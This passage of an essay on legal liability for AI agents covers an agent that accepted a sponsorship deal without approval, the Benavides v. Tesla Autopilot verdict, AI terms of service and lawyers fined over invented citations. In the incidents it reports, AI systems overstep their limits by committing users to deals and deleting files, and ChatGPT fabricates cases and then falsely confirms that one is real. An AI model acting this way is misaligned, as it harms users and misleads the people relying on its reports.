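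A court could check whether a product has these features without deciding how a reasonable neural network would behave. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before some technically risky operations. Yao thinks they should also ask before legally important ones, such as large financial commitments or public claims of fact about someone.

A promise is harder to detect than a `volumeDelete` command, which a program can recognise by its name. "That works for us, please send the invoice" might commit Heyneman to $31,000, or to nothing if the invoice is for a free badge. The agent has to recognise from the conversation that it is about to accept a deal, and an agent that misjudged the deal may also fail to notice that it is accepting one. A separate program that looks for prices and words of agreement in outgoing messages would catch many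 such promises, but it would also raise some false alarms.

Yao's answer on autonomous modes is sensible. A user who knowingly turns off confirmations after a specific warning takes on more of the fault. But turning on "send replies autonomously" does not permit every reply the agent might invent, just as letting an assistant answer letters does not mean agreeing to sponsor a conference.

### Is the user like someone who hires a contractor?

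Yao argues for shifting fault to the developer in cases like Davos by comparing the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. Someone who controls how a worker does the job is usually the worker's employer and is liable for harm the worker negligently causes. But a person who specifies only the result, as a homeowner does with a roofer, generally isn't liable for the contractor's negligent methods. Heyneman specified a result but did not choose whom the agent texted or what terms it offered, so Yao compares him to the homeowner.

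The comparison is right about practical control. Heyneman could not prevent a bad decision he did not know the agent was about to make, and Shortwave could have added a confirmation step for every customer at once. But the contractor rule is a weak basis for making the developer pay.

Under the contractor rule, the injured person can still sue the contractor. A roofer is liable for the damage and has money or insurance to pay for it. When the contractor is software, the rule removes the user's liability without making anyone else liable. Yao fills this gap by comparing the developer to a company that gave a contractor dangerous tools and failed to limit their use. That may be a good reason to hold a developer liable, but it is an argument about product design and doesn't depend on treating the software as a contractor.

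The rule also concerns accidents more than contracts. A company that hires an outside lawyer to settle a dispute is bound by any settlement within the lawyer's authority, even though it doesn't control how the lawyer negotiates. Courts decide whether a promise is binding by looking at the agent's authority rather than at who controlled the agent's methods. The Davos incident involved a promise, so the Restatement's questions about what Heyneman wanted and what the businessman reasonably believed fit it better than the control test does.

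Even if the control test is the right one, it may not favour the user. American courts usually consider whether the employer had the right to control the work, even if the employer didn't use it. A homeowner cannot normally tell a roofer how to hold the hammer, but many agents let users watch each step, interrupt and rewrite any message. Heyneman gave up that control by going to bed. If courts counted only the control that users exercised, people could reduce their responsibility by giving vaguer instructions and paying less attention. Yao's provision for shared fault limits this problem only for users who knowingly grant very broad powers.

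In many US states, people also cannot use negligence or product liability to recover purely financial losses from a product that merely worked badly. They have to rely on their contract with the seller. The $31,000 bill is a purely financial loss, with no injury or damaged property, so Shortwave's contract with Heyneman might matter more than either the contractor rule or Yao's standard.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Yao, arguing that whoever receives a service is responsible for choosing to use it, because they were free to refuse. On this view, the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for what the agent does, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. Burgess accepts that negligence by others can change how responsibility is divided.

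This is a fair reason to hold Heyneman responsible for choosing an agent and letting it work overnight, but a poor one to hold him responsible for a sponsorship he had no chance to refuse. The principle also applies to the businessman, who could have asked for a signed agreement before treating a text exchange as a $31,000 deal. If everyone who receives something is responsible for accepting it, the principle alone is not enough to decide how to divide the loss between the two men.

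Mukherjee and Chang (2025) argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that human and machine contributions often become impossible to separate, because each responds to what the other did before. This is a problem for Yao's use of logs. The argument is most convincing for creative work, such as a report that a person and an AI have revised twenty times. In Davos there was one request and one night of messages, and the log should show when the agent accepted the price. The contributions would be harder to separate if Tasklet had suggested sponsorship a week earlier and Heyneman had replied "interesting, keep looking".

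The company most likely to face a claim may also be the one that keeps the log. Yao acknowledges this problem and would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective. California's AB 316 already stops companies from escaping liability merely by pleading that the AI acted autonomously.

### How often agents ask, and the cost of asking

Goff's rule and Yao's standard both depend on an agent recognising when it should ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They took real programming problems, removed details, and compared agents that had to guess with agents that could question a simulated user. Asking improved results on the incomplete problems by up to 74 percent. But the models struggled to tell incomplete problems from complete ones, so many failed to recognise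 when to ask. Those models are now well out of date, and a simulated user, unlike a real one, is never annoyed or unavailable.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which looked at actual use, found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. So at least one widely used agent asks quite often, but the figure doesn't measure how often it guessed when it should have asked, which is what matters for a case like Heyneman's.

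A well-chosen question can save more time than it takes. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues trained a model to produce a good result over a whole conversation instead of a good next reply, which made it more likely to ask questions. In a study with 201 people, the model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. These users were at the keyboard, so the model's questions did not hold up the work for eight hours.

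As a rough rule, an agent should ask when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, exceeds the trouble of asking. Suppose Heyneman's agent had been 95 percent sure that he would accept the sponsorship. The remaining 5 percent chance of an unwanted 24,000-franc bill is an expected loss of 1,200 francs, which easily justifies sending him a message and waiting until morning. The agent might have been much less sure whether to open a text with "Hi" or "Dear", but a wrong choice would have done almost no harm.

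By this rule, Lee's advice to approve every email before it is sent is too cautious for most messages. If the agent had written to fifty people overnight, Heyneman would have had fifty drafts to read in the morning and no meetings. He needed it to send the forty-nine harmless messages and hold back the one that accepted a price.

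## Benavides v. Tesla: a driver two-thirds at fault and a maker one-third

A fast-moving car cannot message its driver and wait for an answer, as Heyneman's agent could have, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will treat each press of a pedal. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign at 62 miles per hour in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver, George McGee, had a foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a phone on the floor. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent.

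### The crash on Card Sound Road

McGee was driving home from work, a trip of about 100 miles, with Tesla's Autopilot on. Autopilot's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control managed the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer kept the car in its lane. The industry classes Autopilot as Level 2 automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which means the driver has to supervise it constantly.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. Away from highways, the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. As in an ordinary car, the pedal overrode the cruise control, which would have resumed when he lifted his foot. Autosteer stayed on, so McGee controlled the speed directly while the software determined the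 steering.

About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. Then McGee, who was on hold with an airline, dropped his phone and reached down for it. Meanwhile the car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and never braked. Autopilot shut off with only a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, which at 62 miles per hour left roughly 150 feet. The car crossed a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Benavides and Angulo, who were standing next to it.

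McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He pressed the pedal because he wanted to go faster, and nothing suggests that he also wanted to drive through the junction. The two sides never agreed whether pressing the pedal had also switched off the car's emergency braking.

### Tesla's case against the driver

In its post-verdict motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had driven through this junction dozens of times, and he agreed that the car had stopped there only because he braked. He admitted knowing that the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to watch for stop signs. He could see the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him eleven seconds to react even at his speed. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

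The car's detection of the Tahoe is weaker evidence against Tesla than it seems. Tesla says the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not steer or brake. In 2019, emergency braking systems were designed to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and the Tahoe was off the road, side-on and in the dark. A car that braked for every object beside the road would often stop needlessly, and the car behind might hit it. Tesla says tests of the best 2019 models showed that none could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. It also says the plaintiffs never named a car that would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go'".

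This is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked, but a weaker one to the plaintiffs' other claims, which concern what happened before McGee reached for the phone.

### Where drivers could use Autopilot, and how the car checked on them

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the plaintiffs' claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. She let the jury hear the claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She allowed the warning claim partly because drivers might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in a manual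 they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

One design claim was that Tesla should have blocked Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for. The manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on along Card Sound Road, which has two lanes and no central divider. After investigating an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. Both McGee and Tesla made a permission error, because McGee used Autosteer on a road the manual excluded and Tesla could have blocked it there. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating.

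The other claim was about driver attention, which the car judged by sensing hands on the steering wheel. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that some owners fooled the sensor by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. A driver who ignored the warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into Park and back into Drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted in and out of Park, and drove on. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second.

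Tesla replies that monitoring had nothing to do with the crash, because the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel for at least the last twenty seconds. That seems to help the plaintiffs more than Tesla, because it means the car treated McGee as attentive while he was looking at the floor. A camera pointed at his face might have detected that he was looking down, though it is less certain that a warning would have made him look up in time.

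Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought a longer suspension would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have lost the use of Autopilot that day. She admitted that he might still have picked up his phone. However, a driver who knows the car isn't steering itself has a strong reason not to reach for the floor at 62 miles per hour.

### Did the marketing mislead McGee?

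Before McGee bought the car, Tesla declared in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. He said in the same remarks that Tesla would keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

The evidence that any of this influenced McGee is thin. Nobody showed that he had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy. But he recalled that he had probably watched videos about the car's features, including one of people driving hands-free. Cummings had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

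Regulators took the name Autopilot more seriously. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) called it misleading and noted that other makers generally used words such as "assist". According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026), Tesla stopped using the brand in California after the state objected to its marketing.

McGee accepted in front of the jury that driving the car was entirely his responsibility, so he does not seem to have believed that it drove itself. But he had counted on Autopilot to help when he made a mistake. He felt that "it failed me", according to the transcript quoted by Insurance Journal. He also thought that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A warning that the driver is responsible would not correct that belief, because a driver can accept responsibility and still expect the car to intervene.

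### Why people stop watching automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching, because even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without practice and the automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the person needs those skills most.

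A better system can make drivers less attentive. If Autopilot had drifted out of its lane every ten minutes, McGee would have had to keep his eyes on the road. When it steers well for months, a driver learns that looking away usually has no consequences.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley developed this point in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* in 1997. They defined misuse as over-reliance, in which people trust automation to do more than it can and fail to monitor it. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would help, often because of false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without considering how the automation will affect the people who work with it. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can lead to misuse, so over-reliance is partly a product of design. They drew on laboratory studies in which people monitored an automated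 system while doing other tasks. People missed more failures when the system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. They monitored it well when they had nothing else to do.

The word "misuse" can cause confusion in court. When Tesla writes that manufacturers are not responsible for every misuse of their products, it means the driver did something wrong. Parasuraman and Riley use the word to describe how people behave with a certain kind of machine, without saying who should have prevented that behavior.

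NHTSA's findings about Autopilot closely match their account. The agency concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and its power over the car made drivers confident in it. These findings were published about five years after the Key Largo crash, so they are better evidence that the problem existed than that Tesla understood it in 2019. But Tesla already had the NTSB's recommendation and the record of McGee's own strikeouts before the crash.

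Tesla objects that McGee was an aggressive driver, not a complacent one, but a person can be reckless about speed and complacent about steering at the same time. Bainbridge's half-hour limit explains little about McGee, because he was certainly not monitoring a dull display. Over-reliance fits better, since he took over the speed and left the car to steer and, as he supposed, to look out for obstacles.

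### How the jury arrived at $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses, then divided the responsibility. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of each award. Dividing those shares by 0.33 gives the full amounts, which agree with the $70 million for Angulo in Tesla's motion and the total of about $129 million in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

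| | Full amount | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensation | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.6 million |

The remaining 67 percent of the compensation, about $86 million, is McGee's share, and Tesla does not have to pay any of it. McGee was not a defendant in this trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

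Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so the jury did not reduce them for McGee's fault. They make up 82 percent of what Tesla owes. They depend on how bad Tesla's conduct was, not on its share of the blame for the crash. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous product could be one-third responsible for a particular crash and still deserve severe punishment. The finding that Tesla's conduct was that bad is the more doubtful part of the verdict.

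### The judge's ruling and the appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and on 9 July business groups and three state attorneys general filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

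The punitive damages look more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Florida allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm, argues in its brief that a company that followed industry standards and took steps to reduce the risk cannot have acted with the disregard for life that punitive damages require, and that punishment is inappropriate when someone else was mainly at fault.

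Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, and Tesla and the attorneys general want the court to base that limit on Tesla's $42.6 million share rather than the full $129 million. That would cap punitive damages at about $128 million, cutting the award by $72 million. If the court uses the full amount, the cap is $387 million and the award stands. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of compensation it owes.

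Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. In its August motion, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had used the data to suggest a cover-up, although the judge had earlier found no bad faith. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate". Yao's worry about the company that keeps the log applies here too, since a driver who says the car failed depends on records the maker holds.

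### Who could have avoided the crash most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to decide such cases without starting from blame. He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, so it should usually place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is in the best position to compare those two costs and act on the comparison.

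In the last few seconds, McGee was the person who could most easily have avoided the crash. He could have left the phone on the floor, which would only have interrupted a call about a flight. Benavides and Angulo could have done little to avoid it other than park somewhere else.

But Calabresi's argument also applies to decisions made long before the crash. Suppose a week's suspension after repeated strikeouts would inconvenience 100,000 drivers by $10 each, for a total of $1 million, and prevent one fatal crash that would cost $10 million. Tesla could make that change for every driver with a software update. The drivers could also prevent the crash by never looking away, but their own safety and the traffic laws already give them good reasons to watch the road. If some look away anyway, the threat of a lawsuit probably wouldn't change much. McGee had no way to compare the costs of different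 monitoring systems, while Tesla had data from every car.

The real figures could be less favourable. Tesla recalled its cars to fix the driver-assistance system after NHTSA's preliminary findings, and NHTSA later noted 20 further crashes. If drivers can get around a precaution and it prevents few crashes, its cost is high relative to its benefit.

The argument also doesn't easily produce a 67 to 33 split. Under the simple form of Calabresi's principle, Tesla would bear the whole cost if it was the cheapest avoider and none if McGee was. Dividing the cost makes more sense where each party could take a different precaution. McGee could watch the road on this drive, and Tesla could make it harder for inattentive drivers to keep using Autopilot. Neither would have much reason to take precautions if it knew the other would always pay.

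### The industry's answer

In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other trade groups argue that drivers have been reckless for as long as there have been cars, and that manufacturers should not have to insure everyone against them. They say Tesla had no duty to warn that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone can kill someone, because everyone knows it. They add that more warnings would only teach people to ignore all of them.

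This is right about warnings of obvious dangers, such as not watching the road, but the plaintiffs had a less obvious one in mind. Drivers may not know that a light press on the accelerator stops the car from braking for traffic while it goes on steering. Tesla did display an alert about this, which weakens the plaintiffs' case, although McGee had to be looking at the dashboard to read it.

The Chamber also argues that Tesla should not have to go beyond the industry's normal practice. According to Tesla, more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019. Only four used a camera to monitor the driver, and only the Cadillac CT-6, which was designed for hands-free driving, restricted where drivers could use its system. By this argument, if Tesla's design was defective, almost all the others were too.

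That makes a finding of defect harder to accept, but common practice can still be inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Florida's statute tells juries to consider "the state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product was made, which is not the same as what most companies sold. The Cadillac and the four cars with cameras show that two of the plaintiffs' proposals were technically possible in 2019. No car braked for obstacles like the Tahoe, so Tesla's argument is much stronger on that point.

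The Chamber also summarises the law selectively when it writes that a product must meet ordinary consumers' expectations when used "as intended". The test it quotes earlier in the same brief adds "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The omitted words matter here because Tesla had recorded McGee's inattention 23 times. Florida courts hold that a maker is not liable for every foreseeable accident, so those records don't settle the case, but they make it hard to describe his behaviour as a surprise.

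In its best argument, which is about incentives, the Chamber calls the verdict an "innovation tax" and points out that Tesla might have faced less risk in court if it had sold a car with no driver assistance. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents ten deaths and causes one. If its maker has to pay for the one death and gets no credit for the ten it prevented, it may decide not to sell the system, and nine more people will die. Buyers will pay the maker something for their own safety, but pedestrians who benefit pay nothing.

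That is a reason to be cautious about very large punitive awards, but a weaker objection to Tesla's paying a third of the compensation. If a maker pays nothing for crashes that its system makes more likely, it has less reason to improve the monitoring, even when that would save lives without losing any of the system's benefits. According to Marquette University Law School, how far companies must go to make their products foolproof is an old question in product liability. The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to limit where Autopilot would work, use a camera to watch the driver and make the car brake for obstacles outside the lane. The longer suspension that Cummings favoured was more modest, since it would have affected only drivers the car had already detected not paying attention.

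### When a car should doubt the pedal

Tesla's argument that McGee was telling the car to go assumes that a car should accelerate whenever the driver presses the accelerator. Regulators have already made an exception for pedal errors, in which a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. UN Regulation No. 175, adopted in 2024, covers devices that limit acceleration when they detect a probable pedal error. Typically, the car is standing still with an obstacle about a metre ahead, and the driver presses the accelerator hard.

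A pedal error is a slip in Norman's sense, and an unusually easy one for a machine to detect, because hardly anyone has a good reason to accelerate at full power towards a wall a metre away. If the device intervenes by mistake, the driver loses a few seconds, whereas a missed pedal error may send the car through a shop window or into someone.

Ignoring the accelerator is more dangerous at higher speeds. A driver who presses the pedal to the floor may be joining a motorway or getting out of the way of a lorry, and a car that didn't respond could cause a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. That finding explains why Autopilot did not control the car's speed, but does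 not show that the driver meant to press that pedal. A full press towards a house may be a mistake, but a moving car has less time and less certain information for detecting one than a car parked in front of a wall.

McGee pressed the accelerator deliberately to go faster, as drivers using cruise control often do. Both sides agreed that he never pushed it down by more than 20 percent. A pedal-error device of the kind the UN regulation describes would not have intervened. The car's software had no basis for inferring that he didn't want to drive at 62 miles per hour on an open road.

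The car had more reason to doubt that McGee still wanted to keep going when the road was about to end. An approaching stop sign, a parked vehicle and no sign of braking suggest that a driver has not seen the junction, even if the driver is pressing the accelerator. Automatic braking would have been a risky response with the technology of 2019. A loud chime would have been less risky. It might have made McGee look up, and it would only have annoyed a driver who was about to brake anyway. Tesla is right that too many false alarms make drivers tune them out, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. Tesla would also have had to connect the shadow mode to the alarm, and it is unclear how reliable that would have been.

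So a maker should be expected to allow for the possibility that a driver didn't mean an input when a mistake is likely and the system can respond in a way that does little harm if the driver did mean it. The case for this is stronger when the system has taken over part of the driving. In a car without Autosteer, a driver who looks at the floor for several seconds will often feel the car drift or hear the tyres leave the road. Autosteer removed that warning by keeping McGee's car in its lane, and Tesla had provided no substitute that worked while his hand was on the wheel.

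## Terms of service that make users answer for what the AI produces

Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways, but the car let George McGee turn it on elsewhere. Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents put similar limits in their terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account. The terms also set out in advance who bears a loss, and it is mostly the user. Because they apply to every customer, they are a better test of whether AI companies shift blame onto users than Amazon's statement about Kiro, which was one company's view of one incident.

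### Two studies of the contracts

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, from the position of a consumer in the EU. They collected the 21 documents containing these terms in November 2025. They asked 59 questions about each service's terms, including who is liable for inputs (what the user types or uploads) and outputs (what the AI produces). Two people read each service's terms independently.

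All six companies made users solely responsible for both inputs and outputs and accepted no liability for either. They promised no level of accuracy and reserved the right to change the service without notice. Users could lose their accounts if their outputs broke the rules, but no company explained how users could control what the model produced.

Pandit and colleagues concede that it may be fair to hold users responsible for inputs, since users choose them. But an output also depends on how the company built the model and on the system prompt (instructions the company adds to the user's own), and users control neither. If an output breaks the rules, users can only reword the request and hope for a better result.

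The researchers' difficulties suggest how hard the terms are to read. The two readers' records differed in 86 cases, and in 57 of those only one reader had recorded an answer. They were working from a list of questions, which someone opening an account does not have.

The study covers only the wording of the terms, not advertising or help pages, and no court has tested its argument that some clauses may be unfair under EU consumer law. Some of the clauses are ordinary, since software companies have long refused to promise that their products will work. Making users responsible for outputs is a bigger change. A contract that makes people responsible for a letter they write in a word processor adds little, because they choose every word. When the software writes the letter, the same clause makes them responsible for words they did not choose.

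*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found a similar pattern in programmers' tools. Two researchers independently read the February 2026 versions of 14 documents covering nine products, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. The companies generally let users own the code that the AI writes and make them responsible for whether it is correct and legal. They differ in how much legal risk they pass on to users. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform, while Cursor's maker, Anysphere, lists the kinds of claim users must cover, such as those over unlawful use.

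The sample is uneven (for Amazon's coding tool, it contains only a service-level agreement from 2023), but Treude's main observation does not depend on any one company. The contracts treat delegating work to an agent as another way of using a tool, so a programmer who lets an agent change forty files overnight is as responsible for the result as one who accepts a single suggested line. Treude thinks this made sense when the AI was a sophisticated autocomplete, and leaves open whether it still does. The deletions at PocketOS and elsewhere suggest that it often doesn't, because the users had no real chance to check each step.

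### Who answers for an agent's actions

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a clause specifically for "dots", the autonomous agents in ChatGPT. It tells users, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also provide suitable oversight, which includes giving clear instructions, setting appropriate limits and reviewing what the agents do.

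Those three duties match three of the four labels used here: instruction errors, permission errors and checking errors. No duty matches interpretation errors, because only the software can make them. The user is still responsible for them, since they lead to actions on the user's behalf. If one of these agents had agreed to Sebastian Heyneman's sponsorship deal, the clause would seem to make him responsible even if his instructions and limits had been faultless. He could dispute this, because the clause does not settle whether an agent acting against his instructions is acting on his behalf.

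Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describes interpretation errors more directly. Under these terms, users are responsible for "all Actions" and acknowledge that these may not be "error free or operate as you intended". They should not rely on outputs or actions without confirming their accuracy. Users can check an answer before relying on it, but an action has often happened before anyone can check it, as when Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus.

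Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025) make users "solely responsible" for the actions they request and for the consequences. The terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", although they also cover shopping and automated tasks. Microsoft has confirmed that the phrase needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*.

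The three companies differ most in what they ask of individuals when someone else makes a claim. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, require an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) only from businesses and organisations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an agent's actions | The user | The user | The user |
| Duty to check | Evaluate output before using or sharing it | Confirm outputs and actions before relying on them | Check information before deciding or acting |
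| Individuals must indemnify the company | No | Yes | Yes |

If Heyneman had used Claude under the consumer terms and the Swiss businessman had sued Anthropic over the sponsorship, the indemnity, read literally, would make Heyneman pay Anthropic's legal fees and any damages on top of his own loss. The indemnity is the harshest of the clauses, and judging by OpenAI's terms, a company can probably serve individuals without it.

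OpenAI and Anthropic also cap what they owe users. Anthropic's limit is the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, and OpenAI's is the same but with twelve months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, even if an agent deleted files worth far more.

These clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and the EU does not let makers exclude liability for defective products by contract. The clauses also bind only those who accepted them. The car rental companies that lost their bookings did not accept Anysphere's terms by being customers of PocketOS. A contract can make a user bear the loss from an interpretation error, but it cannot establish what happened or make the error the user's.

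### Risks that the companies accept

Some clauses protect the customer. If a third party claims that an output infringes its intellectual property, OpenAI promises to cover its Enterprise customers and those who build its models into their own software. The promise does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored or switched off OpenAI's safety or citation features, or modified the output.

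This divides the risk more carefully than the consumer terms do. OpenAI takes on a risk that comes partly from its training data, which customers cannot inspect, and customers bear the risk if they switch off a safeguard. OpenAI could offer something similar for agents by covering losses from actions outside a user's stated limits, unless the user had turned off confirmations. It may be reluctant because an agent's actions on a user's files are harder to price than copyright claims. Unlike individuals, large businesses can also negotiate their terms.

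Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI providers' terms in April 2026, notes that a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can accept duties to its customers that the model's maker does not. Shortwave, for example, could promise to pay for any deal that its agent, Tasklet, makes without the user's approval.

### Do the companies' reasons justify the terms?

OpenAI explains that some outputs will be inaccurate because machine learning is probabilistic. No company can guarantee every answer from such a system. Users also know things the company does not, especially how they will use an answer. A wrong date does far more harm in a visa application than in a pub quiz, and the user may never say which it is for. A subscription of $20 a month also cannot insure against every possible loss, and Anthropic tells users that it would not offer the service without its limits on liability.

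These are good reasons to refuse to guarantee each answer and to expect users to check what they can, but weaker reasons to make users bear every loss. Users can predict the output no better than the company can, and usually worse. The company can also study errors across all its customers, as Tesla could study data from every car, which by Guido Calabresi's argument makes the company the better judge of which errors are worth preventing.

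Marketing also matters, because a company that encourages people to trust its answers has a weaker case for blaming them when they don't check. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states accuse it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe and of falsely presenting them as "trustworthy and reliable". OpenAI may be able to defeat these lawsuits.

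### Lawyers who filed invented cases

The best-known case on the duty to check is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that would help Mata avoid dismissal, and the brief cited several that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases and the court asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated.

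In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. As Yao recounts, the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting fake cases and continuing to defend them after others questioned whether the cases existed. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI.

Schwartz made no instruction error, because nobody should have to specify that the cases must be real. ChatGPT's invention of cases was at least as bad as an interpretation error, since no competent human assistant would make them up. But Schwartz clearly made a checking error when he asked ChatGPT to confirm its own answer. That was no real check, for much the same reason that an agent's apology is weak evidence of what it did.

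The fine did not stop other lawyers. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide about material AI had invented. The list leaves out inventions that judges missed, and not every case on it ended in a penalty. Some penalties have been larger than Schwartz's. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written a draft himself and then used ChatGPT to improve it. Here the software did misinterpret the task, since a request to improve the writing is not a request for new quotations, but the lawyer still should have read the result.

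Courts are right to hold lawyers to a strict duty. A lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Lawyers are trained to read decisions and can look them up in databases, usually within minutes. Their clients pay them to do this, and judges rely on it.

Few of these conditions apply to someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement. Under OpenAI's terms, they should not treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, but they may have turned to it because they cannot afford a professional. People who represent themselves in court are somewhere in between. They must also make a reasonable inquiry, but often without legal training or a subscription to a legal database. A judge can fairly strike out any invented cases they cite and be more lenient about the penalty.

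### Choosing a better model or writing a better prompt

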